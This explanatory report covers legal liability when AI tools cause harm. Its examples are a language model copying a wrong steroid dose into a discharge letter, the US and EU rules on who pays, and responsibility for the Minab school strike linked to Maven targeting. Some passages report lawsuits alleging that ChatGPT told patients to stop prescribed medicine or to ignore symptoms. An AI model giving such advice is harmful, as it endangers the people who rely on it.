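Whether anyone has to pay a harmed patient depends on the law of negligence and defective products, which differs between the United States and Europe. Once a hospital or one of its suppliers has paid, their contracts determine how they share the loss.

The discharge letter for a 71-year-old woman with lung disease listed 50 milligrams of prednisolone a day instead of 15 because the language model had copied a transcription error. The hospital doctor signed the letter, and her family doctor kept her on 50 milligrams. Six weeks later she was back in hospital with a severe infection, which high doses of steroids make more likely.

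American courts have little precedent for cases in which medical AI harms a patient. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, inside and outside medicine. Few involved AI, and the courts didn't seem to distinguish AI from other software. Lawyers therefore have to argue from older cases about ordering screens, surgical microscopes and heart tests.

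The table shows the claims she could bring under US law. She also has to prove that the wrong dose caused her infection, whichever party she sues.

| Party | Its duty | What she must prove | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | To treat her as a competent colleague would | A competent doctor would have corrected the dose | Other doctors check drafts no more closely |
| Hospital | To choose, test and maintain its tools with care | It skipped a step that a careful hospital would have taken | It did what other hospitals do |
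| Platform vendor | To design a reasonably safe product and warn of its dangers | A specific flaw, and in most states a safer design | Software isn't a product, and the doctor made the decision |
| Model developer | To supply a component that isn't itself defective | The model was defective, or the developer helped to design the tool | The model only copied the transcript |

### The doctor's signature

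A malpractice claim generally depends on what other specialists would have done. The doctor has a weak defence on the dose because she dictated "fifteen" herself and then signed a letter with a different number. The patient's lawyer doesn't need to explain how a language model works to show this. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that clinicians answer for mistakes in their notes whether or not they used AI to write them.

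Suppose the letter had also listed a medicine that a pharmacist stopped on the fourth day. That error would be harder to blame on the doctor, because the search missed the pharmacist's note and nothing on her screen mentioned it.

The standard of care may change as doctors adopt AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that reasonable practice may come to include using AI, and Mello and Guha think courts could eventually see a failure to adopt such tools as harmful. If most doctors come to skim AI drafts for thirty seconds, a careless doctor who does the same could also argue that she followed common practice. Courts in some states would reject that defence because they ask what a reasonable doctor would do, even if most doctors do less.

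Causation may be the hardest thing for this patient to prove, since people with lung disease get infections anyway. A US court normally asks whether the wrong dose more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose 10 in 100 such patients would get this infection on 15 milligrams and 18 in 100 on 50. The higher dose then accounts for 8 of the 18 infections, so the chance that it caused hers is about 44%, and she loses on those figures alone. If 25 in 100 would get it on the higher dose, the chance is 15/25, or 60%, and she can win. The mistake therefore has to more than double the risk, unless her record contains other evidence that the steroid caused the infection.

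### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Researchers have tested how jurors might react in US malpractice cases involving AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the abnormality. They were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed it, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

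Telling study participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards radiologists who had disagreed with it, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. A hospital that has measured its tool's error rate could therefore help its patients and also help its doctors in court.

In the research team's follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about the same wrong conclusion, but some learned that the radiologist had reviewed the scan once and others that he had reviewed it twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty after one review, compared with 53% after two. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 22-point difference is about 11 points.

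The patient was no better off after the second review, so hospitals could adopt a workflow to look careful to a jury rather than to catch errors. Doctors also have a reason to follow software they doubt, because in the experiments, rejecting advice that turned out to be right looked especially bad. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants laws that protect doctors who decline an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

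These results probably don't carry over fully to the discharge letter. The participants read short summaries and, unlike a real jury, didn't have to agree on a verdict. More importantly, the radiologists had to read a difficult image, whereas the doctor only had to remember what she had dictated, so jurors may be less willing to excuse her for signing the wrong number.

### The hospital's own negligence

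A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and it can also be negligent itself. Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, they could sue for ordinary negligence rather than malpractice. This can make it easier for patients to sue, because many states impose extra requirements on malpractice claims, such as a certificate from an expert before the case can begin.

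The woman's lawyer would ask whether the hospital had tested the tool on its own letters, how long it gave doctors to check each one, and what it did after earlier complaints. The hospital can reply that other hospitals do no more and that no regulator requires it to test exempt software. This defence will weaken as more hospitals run such tests.

KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI. A hospital that makes doctors use a tool but leaves them no time to question its output might have trouble showing that it complied.

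In practice, the hospital often pays. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, says that providers are liable in most US states when a tool they use harms a patient. He also describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who is responsible for software that acts more independently.

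### Is the software a product?

A harmed patient would want the vendor's tool treated as a product, because liability under product law depends on whether the tool was defective and doesn't always require proof that its maker was careless. US courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it isn't tangible. In one case outside medicine, a court dismissed design-defect claims because it didn't regard algorithms as products and saw a possible conflict with free speech.

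Other rulings are more favourable to patients. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court allowed a claim that a hospital system's confusing screens had led physicians to believe they had scheduled treatment when they hadn't. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a consumer chatbot company. The case settled in early 2026, so the claims never went to trial.

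Even if the tool counts as a product, showing that it produced a wrong dose isn't enough. Mello and Guha found that claims tend to fail when plaintiffs can't identify a specific flaw, and most states also require a reasonable, safer alternative design. Redesigning a language model would be nearly impossible for the plaintiff, but she can propose a change to the surrounding software instead. A simple rule could have compared the letter's dose with the one the nurses had been giving, and the screen could have highlighted the difference. An engineer can explain that alternative to a jury quickly, provided the vendor has kept the transcript and the prompt.

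The vendor's best defence is that a doctor stood between the product and the patient. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, US law lets manufacturers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters. This suits a drug with a known side effect, because the doctor can watch for it. A warning that any sentence the model writes may be false gives her much less to act on. The defence mainly answers claims that the vendor failed to warn, so it may not help a vendor whose product lacked an obvious check.

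In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, decided in Alabama in 2023, heart-screening software wrongly classified a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal. He died weeks later. The court let the claim against his physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the software's developer, partly because the developer's licensing agreement left final decisions to physicians. The patient hadn't signed that agreement, but under the court's reasoning, such a clause can still weaken a patient's case.

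Federal law blocks some injury claims in state courts over devices that the FDA has reviewed. The vendor of a tool that drafts discharge letters probably can't use this defence, because such tools are usually exempt from that review.

### The model as a component

Under a widely followed US rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A company that sells good steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder unless it helped design the ladder.

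In this case the language model copied "50" from the transcript, so its developer has a strong defence. The speech-to-text model that turned "fifteen" into "50" is also a component, and its maker is a more promising defendant. The result could change if the transcript had been right and the language model had made up the dose. The patient would still have to show that the model was defective, despite the developer's warning to every customer that it sometimes makes mistakes. No court appears to have decided how many mistakes make a general-purpose model defective.

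The Florida case is an early indication of how courts might treat the second situation. The judge let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, on the allegation that it had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the chatbot. Under that reasoning, a developer that only sells access to a model seems less likely to be held liable than one whose engineers help a vendor write the instructions for a medical tool. This gives developers a reason to withhold such help, even though it would probably lead to a better tool.

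### Enforcement and lawsuits so far

The best-known enforcement action over the accuracy of a hospital tool concerned the tool's advertising. At least four major Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, to draft clinical summaries, and the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

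By the 3/n rule, confirming the severe error rate Pieces advertised, about 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 cases without a severe error, or 50,000 hours of checking at ten minutes a case. The doctors who checked GPT-4's notes from mock consultations found major hallucinations in 0.65% of sentences, roughly 650 times the advertised rate. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a serious error, and Pieces may have had far better software, but a buyer couldn't have told from the advertised rate whether either was true.

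The Texas attorney general alleged that the rate was "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces in September 2024. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid no fine. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company must either explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, although the state can end it after one. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its rate accurately.

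The settlement doesn't compensate any patient, but it points to a useful kind of evidence, the advertised error rate. A patient's lawyer can test this factual claim without examining the model's internals. The hospital might also cite it to explain why it trusted the tool.

Lawsuits over note-writing tools have so far concerned privacy. In April 2026 patients sued two Californian health systems for recording consultations with a tool from Abridge, allegedly without consent (Hughes, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*, in National Law Review, describes a similar suit that a mother filed against an Ohio children's hospital on 20 November. Brady found no public malpractice case tied to such a tool by September, but quotes Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, as saying "that doesn't mean there are zero". Some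 claims may have been settled privately, and a patient may never learn that software drafted a letter.

Injury claims over language models mostly concern consumer chatbots. *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a suit by Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, who says ChatGPT told him to stay at home in a recliner while he had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung. He accuses OpenAI of negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and shouldn't replace medical care. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) covers another case, in which David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT advised him on drugs and doses and supported his decision to ignore a prescription.

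The lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, contains the legal argument most useful to other patients. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned how she could stop her seizure medicine over about 25 days. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to reproduce copyrighted text, a firm limit that users can't override, while its guidance on medical advice has less force. The parents' lawyers argue that the company could have set the same firm limit on prescription advice (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). If a court accepts that argument, a plaintiff could use a public document to identify a safer design, without access to the model's weights. The allegations in all these cases are unproven.

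None of these chatbot users had a doctor reviewing the output, so even a clear win for them wouldn't settle how a doctor's signature affects the vendor's liability. Surgeons, not patients, use TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that gained AI functions in 2021, and two patients who had strokes after surgery have sued. TruDi's maker, Acclarent, denies the claims, and its parent company says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that in September 2026 a Texas appeals court turned down Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redactions in documents, without deciding who was at fault. TruDi isn't a language model, though, and no court appears to have ruled on who pays when a doctor signs a harmful draft that a language model wrote.

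### The same patient in the European Union

The EU has answered several of these questions in its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), formally Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state misses the deadline, its patients may have to rely on the old rules for a while, because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another.

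Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) highlights that the directive's introductory text treats the developer of software, including AI, as a manufacturer. The patient can therefore sue the platform vendor without proving that the vendor was careless, but she must prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured her.

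According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This leaves open the hardest question, which is how much safety people are entitled to expect. If the tool puts a wrong dose in one letter in 1,000 and tired doctors do so in two, the vendor will argue that people can't reasonably expect more. The patient will answer that a product that already holds the nurses' records should flag a dose that more than triples. The patient's argument seems better, because it requires only a cheap precaution, not perfection.

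The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the vendor, so the model developer and the maker of the speech software can also be liable. A component maker is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the instructions the vendor gave the component maker. The directive also does not cover a developer that gives away an open-weight model outside any commercial activity, but a vendor that builds the model into a product it sells is still liable if that product is defective.

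Two defences that work in the United States are much weaker here. If a defective product and a doctor's mistake together cause an injury, the doctor's part doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. A contract or a general warning can't remove the manufacturer's liability either. A clause like HeartWise's would therefore give the vendor little protection against the patient's claim, but the vendor could still seek a contribution from others after paying.

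Under the old law, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It now loses this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, that was within its control. A vendor that replaces the model in 2027 therefore can't rely on tests from 2026. A change that substantially alters the product can also make it legally a new one, so a tool that a hospital bought in 2025 could come under the directive after a big enough update. Courts will have to decide whether swapping one language model for another is enough.

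The directive's rules on evidence may help the woman most. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That could include the recording, the prompt and the model version. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor that routinely deletes recordings might say it has nothing to disclose, and the directive doesn't clearly settle that case.

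If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the vendor can try to prove otherwise. This helps when nobody can inspect the model, but it may not help with the infection, because the doubt there comes as much from her lung disease as from the software.

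Manufacturers keep one important defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can limit this defence in some circumstances, so the same injury could lead to different results in two countries. The defence is weak for hallucinations in general, because developers have discussed them for years, but a vendor might use it for an unusual failure after an update.

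The directive doesn't cover negligence by the hospital or the doctor. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have provided access to evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption that a party's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital for rushing its doctors must therefore still rely on their country's ordinary law.

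### Who should pay?

Holding clinicians liable gives them a reason to read carefully. This makes sense for the dose that the doctor dictated herself. But more liability doesn't give a doctor more time, or access to a note the search missed. It may also lead some doctors to avoid tools that reduce errors overall.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants companies to bear more of the loss. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended and to make AI companies carry enough liability insurance. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when a product they require doctors to use causes harm (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). In its framework, the AMA gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability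 for clinical AI*) and criticises contracts in which customers indemnify vendors (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Doctors gain from these proposals. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems.

The AMA's underlying principle is still a good one. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises it as assigning accountability according to authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. But an injured patient can't tell who controlled what. If she has to sue four parties and each blames the others, she may run out of money before a court decides which one is liable.

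Making the hospital liable first would solve that problem. It holds the patient's records, chooses the tool and sets the doctors' workload, and the patient already knows its name. But the hospital would often pay for errors it couldn't have prevented, so this approach works well only if the hospital can recover the money from its suppliers and contracts can't limit that recovery to a year's fees.

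Strict liability for the developer would put pressure on the company that can correct a model for everyone. It fits a case in which an updated model starts inventing doses, but not this patient's case as well, since the language model copied what it received. Strict liability for the platform vendor, which the EU has largely chosen, seems to fit better because most steps between the dictation and the screen are the vendor's work.

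A no-fault fund would pay injured patients whether or not anyone was at fault. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for certain vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. Suppose 100 hospitals send 5 million letters a year, 2% contain an error, and one faulty letter in 1,000 causes a serious injury that costs $200,000. The fund would then pay $20 million a year for 100 injuries, which a levy of $4 a letter would cover. For a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year and pays $200,000 a year for the tool, the levy would double the price.

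Such a fund would help most with smaller injuries. If a claim is worth $60,000 and a lawyer takes a third, the $20,000 fee won't cover much expert evidence about software, so the patient probably won't find a lawyer. A fund could also handle uncertain causes more fairly. In the example with a 44% chance that the steroid caused the infection, a court would award nothing, but a fund could pay 44% of the loss.

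But under a flat levy, a careful vendor would pay as much as a careless one. The fund would need to measure each product's errors and charge accordingly, so that the vendor of a tool with half as many harmful errors would pay $2 a letter. Few hospitals collect those error figures now. Until they do, it is more practical for the hospital to compensate the patient and then recover from the vendor or developer the cost of any harm their part of the system caused. Doctors would be liable for errors they had the information and time to catch.

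## Who answers for a wrongful strike?

A patient who gets a wrong dose can sue the hospital, but the families at Minab, where American missiles killed more than 150 people at a school, have no comparable defendant. Four kinds of responsibility can follow from a wrongful strike. Each has its own test, and a result on one doesn't settle the others. For example, a state can owe compensation even if nobody committed a crime.

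| Responsibility | Who bears it | The test | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The country whose forces attacked | Its forces broke a rule of the law of war | An international court if both states accept it; otherwise the two governments |
| Criminal | Individual commanders, planners and operators | A serious violation, with intent or, on a wider view, recklessness | A national or international criminal court |
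| Disciplinary | Members of the armed forces | They neglected a duty that they knew about or should have known about | Superiors or a court-martial |
| Civil | The contractor | Its negligence or defective product caused the injury, and no immunity applies | Usually a court in the contractor's country |

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, even if they disobey orders. If they break the law, the state owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation (Kumar, 2026, *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*). The United States has usually offered payments without admitting wrongdoing.

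### What an attacker has to check

Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) notes that the Red Cross treats the duty of precaution as customary law, which also binds states that haven't ratified the protocol, and that the US doesn't dispute this.

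The Pentagon's manual describes the standard as diligence, not a duty to do everything possible. A patrol under fire may have seconds to identify a target, while planners who put a fixed building on a list have much longer. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about one working day for a staff of 20. A proper check takes longer, but even a quick look at a recent image of the school would have shown a football pitch. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes a strike based on such old data as hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible.

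If the staff had no time to check, responsibility may lie with whoever set the pace. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest commanders, because they can order checks that a junior officer can't.

The duty doesn't change when software prepares the list. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A careful commander would ask which databases the tool uses, how old their entries can be, and whether it flags contradictions, but wouldn't need to understand the model's weights. If testers have told a command that its model tends to ignore one of two conflicting reports, as models did in WARBENCH, its commander can hardly claim not to have known. More of the fault lies with the officials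 who put the tool into service if nobody tested for this.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, gives commanders little help with such software. It covers autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous systems include weapons with software that finds or ranks possible targets for the operator. But a planning platform such as Maven isn't itself a weapon, so the directive probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, unless that software is part of a weapon system. When CNN asked about the legal guidance for AI in war, a Pentagon official still pointed to this directive and added that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command".

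### When a mistake becomes a crime

Failing to take precautions isn't in itself a war crime, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains. A prosecutor must also prove what the accused knew or intended, and lawyers disagree about how the evidence from Minab meets that test.

Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error caused by an outdated database falls well short of that. Kumar points to the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based experts said the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The Asser Institute goes furthest, arguing that the failure to verify was so obvious that planners could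 hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. The US military generally reads "wilfully" as "deliberately", so recklessness alone wouldn't be enough in its own courts.

Whether someone was reckless depends heavily on what counts as knowing about a risk. Suppose one database entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A staff that strikes 1,000 targets without checking them has a 63% chance of hitting at least one of these buildings, although the chance for any particular target is only 0.1%. Planners who knew about the database's old problems could therefore expect an error somewhere on the list without suspecting the school. This makes the case for recklessness stronger against whoever approved an unchecked list at that speed than against the person who handled one entry.

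Software makes recklessness harder to prove. Recklessness means consciously taking a risk, and an officer who sincerely believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence may not have known there was a risk. Automation bias can therefore serve as a defence even if that belief was unreasonable. It is less useful against a charge of negligence, where the belief must also be reasonable.

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is also criminally responsible for his forces' crimes if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to prevent or punish them. (Just Security applies a stricter test, that he consciously disregarded clear information, but Article 28 uses that test for civilian superiors.) Even the looser test requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. Staff who were only negligent usually haven't committed one, and a language model can't. A commander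 therefore isn't guilty under this rule merely because he should have known that a tool makes mistakes.

The International Criminal Court would also struggle to hear the case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined it, so either Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council would have to refer the case, and the US can veto a referral.

Discipline is more realistic. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code punishes dereliction of duty, which includes neglect. Just Security considers it the best fit for Minab because a prosecutor would only have to show that a particular person had a duty to verify or update the information, knew or should have known of that duty, and didn't carry it out. But Article 92 applies to people in uniform, so it doesn't cover the defence secretary.

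Past cases suggest that any punishment would be light. After US forces hit a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. Its investigators accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the term "war crimes" applied only to intentional acts. After the US relied on an outdated map and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six.

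### Why suits against contractors usually fail

Contractors have three main protections in US courts. The government contractor defence comes from the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot. He survived a crash into the sea in 1983 but drowned because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

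1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

The government is immune from liability for its design choices. The Court reasoned that if contractors had to pay damages for those choices, they would charge the government more.

A second protection matters more in combat. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war, and courts have extended this exclusion to contractors. The closest precedent is *Koohi v. United States*, which concerned the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Victims' families sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, alleging that the system was defective. A federal appeals court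 rejected the claims in 1992. It held that nobody owes a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force in combat, even by mistake, and that the exclusion applies without a formal declaration of war.

The families did eventually receive money, but it came from the US government, which paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims in 1996 to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The US did not admit liability. Iran had based that case partly on a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which the US has since ended, so Iran can't bring a case over Minab on the same basis.

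Lawyers still dispute how far the combat exclusion protects contractors. In *Hencely v. Fluor*, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025, a soldier injured in a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan argued that the exclusion shouldn't protect a contractor that had violated the military's instructions. A similar argument could help the families at Minab only if Palantir had violated its instructions, and no public evidence suggests that it did.

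The third protection is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. Courts sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. In 2010 an appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit alleging that a Boeing subsidiary had arranged flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners. A family suing over Maven would need the target file, the imagery, the prompts and the model version, most of which would be secret.

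### Does a general-purpose model have precise specifications?

The Supreme Court came close to addressing this question in *Boyle*. It said that if an official orders stock helicopters by model number, and their hatches happen to open outward, the government has no significant interest in that feature. A general-purpose language model looks much like the stock helicopter. The Pentagon chooses it by name and version, without specifying how it should treat two reports that repeat the same source.

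The developer has trouble using this defence however the contract is written. Suppose the model's summary lists three independent sources confirming a target when only one does. If the contract requires accurate summaries, the output didn't conform to it, and the defence fails on the second condition. If the contract only names the model, the product conformed, but the defence fails on the first condition because the government didn't approve a precise specification for how the model should count sources.

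The developer's best reply is that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Courts have sometimes treated the military's continued use of equipment with a known flaw as approval of the design. This reply is fairly strong for a weakness the tests revealed but weak for an error nobody had discovered. Models that a developer has adapted to the government's requests, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, may also come closer to having specifications.

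The *Boyle* defence fits Palantir's surrounding software better, because Palantir's engineers and the government can agree in writing on data feeds, search rules and screens. If the Pentagon had approved a screen that left out the date of the latest image, it would have made the kind of choice that the defence protects.

As long as the combat exclusion holds, these questions would rarely matter after a strike, but they would matter more if a model left a maintenance warning out of a helicopter's file and the crew died in training.

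### How blame divides at Minab

In a report dated 14 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, the harshest official conclusion so far. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* quotes the mission's finding that the US acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

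"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the finding concerns a country, not a named person's state of mind. The report isn't binding, although Hindustan Times notes that it adds to evidence that international courts could eventually use. The report's conclusion that the US broke the duty of precaution is much easier to defend than its conclusion on recklessness, which depends on what the planners knew. The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry could help settle that question.

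*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings after publication. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" intentionally attacked a girls' school. His statement addresses intent, but the mission alleged recklessness, and a state can breach the duty of precaution without intent or recklessness. The US military has largely stopped disputing whose missile it was. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

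Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and for deficiencies in the intelligence. It is right about the data, because the false entry was in a government database. But a vendor can be at fault for letting users believe that its product performs a check it doesn't perform. Officials say that staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. It isn't public what Palantir's training and manuals told these staff, or whether the company knew what they expected. If it knew and said nothing, it would have difficulty meeting *Boyle*'s third condition and would bear some of the moral blame.

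The functions Palantir added to Maven after the strike suggest such a check was technically possible. But US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a product was defective, because allowing it would discourage repairs.

On the public evidence, most of the blame belongs to the US government. It kept the database, set the pace of the first day and cut the teams that might have reviewed the site. Individual officers may share the blame if they skipped a check they were responsible for. Palantir's share is smaller and depends on what it told its users. There is no basis yet for blaming the developer of any language model, because nobody has shown that a model affected the choice of target.

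### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that autonomous machines can leave nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for a machine only if they can foresee and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to do that, so he thinks blaming them would be unfair.

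Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He considers three candidates for blame. The programmer can't predict what the weapon will choose, the commander can't control its choice, and the machine can't suffer punishment. Sparrow believes that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for each death, and concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

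Neither argument fits Maven well. People chose the targets, and the Claude models on Pentagon systems didn't keep learning from use. Individual errors can still be hard to predict, but a model's error rate is measurable, and a commander can decide whether that rate is acceptable for the job.

Madeleine Clare Elish has nearly the opposite worry, that the wrong person will be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. At Minab, that person could be a junior officer who entered the school into Maven with the classification the database gave. The Pentagon's formula about "the human operator" and the limits of Article 92 both make this outcome more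 likely.

Critics of Matthias and Sparrow usually reply that command responsibility leaves no gap, because somebody always decided to use the system. Renato Wolf, a law lecturer at the University of Queensland, makes this argument in *Yapay zeka destekli hedef belirlemede savaş suçu sorumluluğu insanlarda kalıyor*, an interview with Turkey's Anadolu news agency. In the same article, Thomas Weigend, a criminal law scholar from Cologne, warns that a gap can remain if the machine can't be guilty and nobody can prove the user's intent. He adds that developers could be prosecuted if they knowingly delivered a system that nobody could control.

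Wolf is right that people keep their duties when they use software, but that doesn't mean a court can convict anyone. The analyst who recorded the changes to the school in 2019 didn't choose the target, and the staff who chose it apparently didn't know about the changes. Each person's failure may be too small for a criminal conviction, even though the failures together were deadly. The same thing happened in Belgrade with a paper map, so this gap in accountability comes mainly from dividing the work among many people. Software can widen it by giving each person another reason to think somebody else has checked.

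A command could narrow the accountability gap by naming, before a campaign starts, the officer who must confirm that the evidence for each target is current. Skipping the check would then be a clear breach of duty. But without enough time and the authority to remove a target, that officer would take the blame for errors they could not prevent.

### What pending laws would change

The proposals in Congress that deal directly with Minab are about disclosure. The Straits Times reports that the House Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of this report and others on civilian harm. In October 2026 negotiators were still working on a joint text. The House wording is weak because the 30 days begin only when the investigation ends. Officials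 say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still calls it ongoing.

Disclosure would help, because even lawmakers who oversee the Pentagon lack basic facts. *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, from the Iranian agency ABNA24, reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of the Senate Armed Services Committee has said there is "no reason to believe" that AI played a part in targeting in Iran, but that she needs to know for certain. Neither disclosure measure would give the families a right to sue a contractor.

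European law doesn't fill the gap either, because the EU's AI Act exempts purely military systems, whether a government or a company runs them. The Act would apply to a hospital's use of the same system, but a European army that buys a targeting tool has to write any requirements on logging, accuracy and human oversight into the contract.
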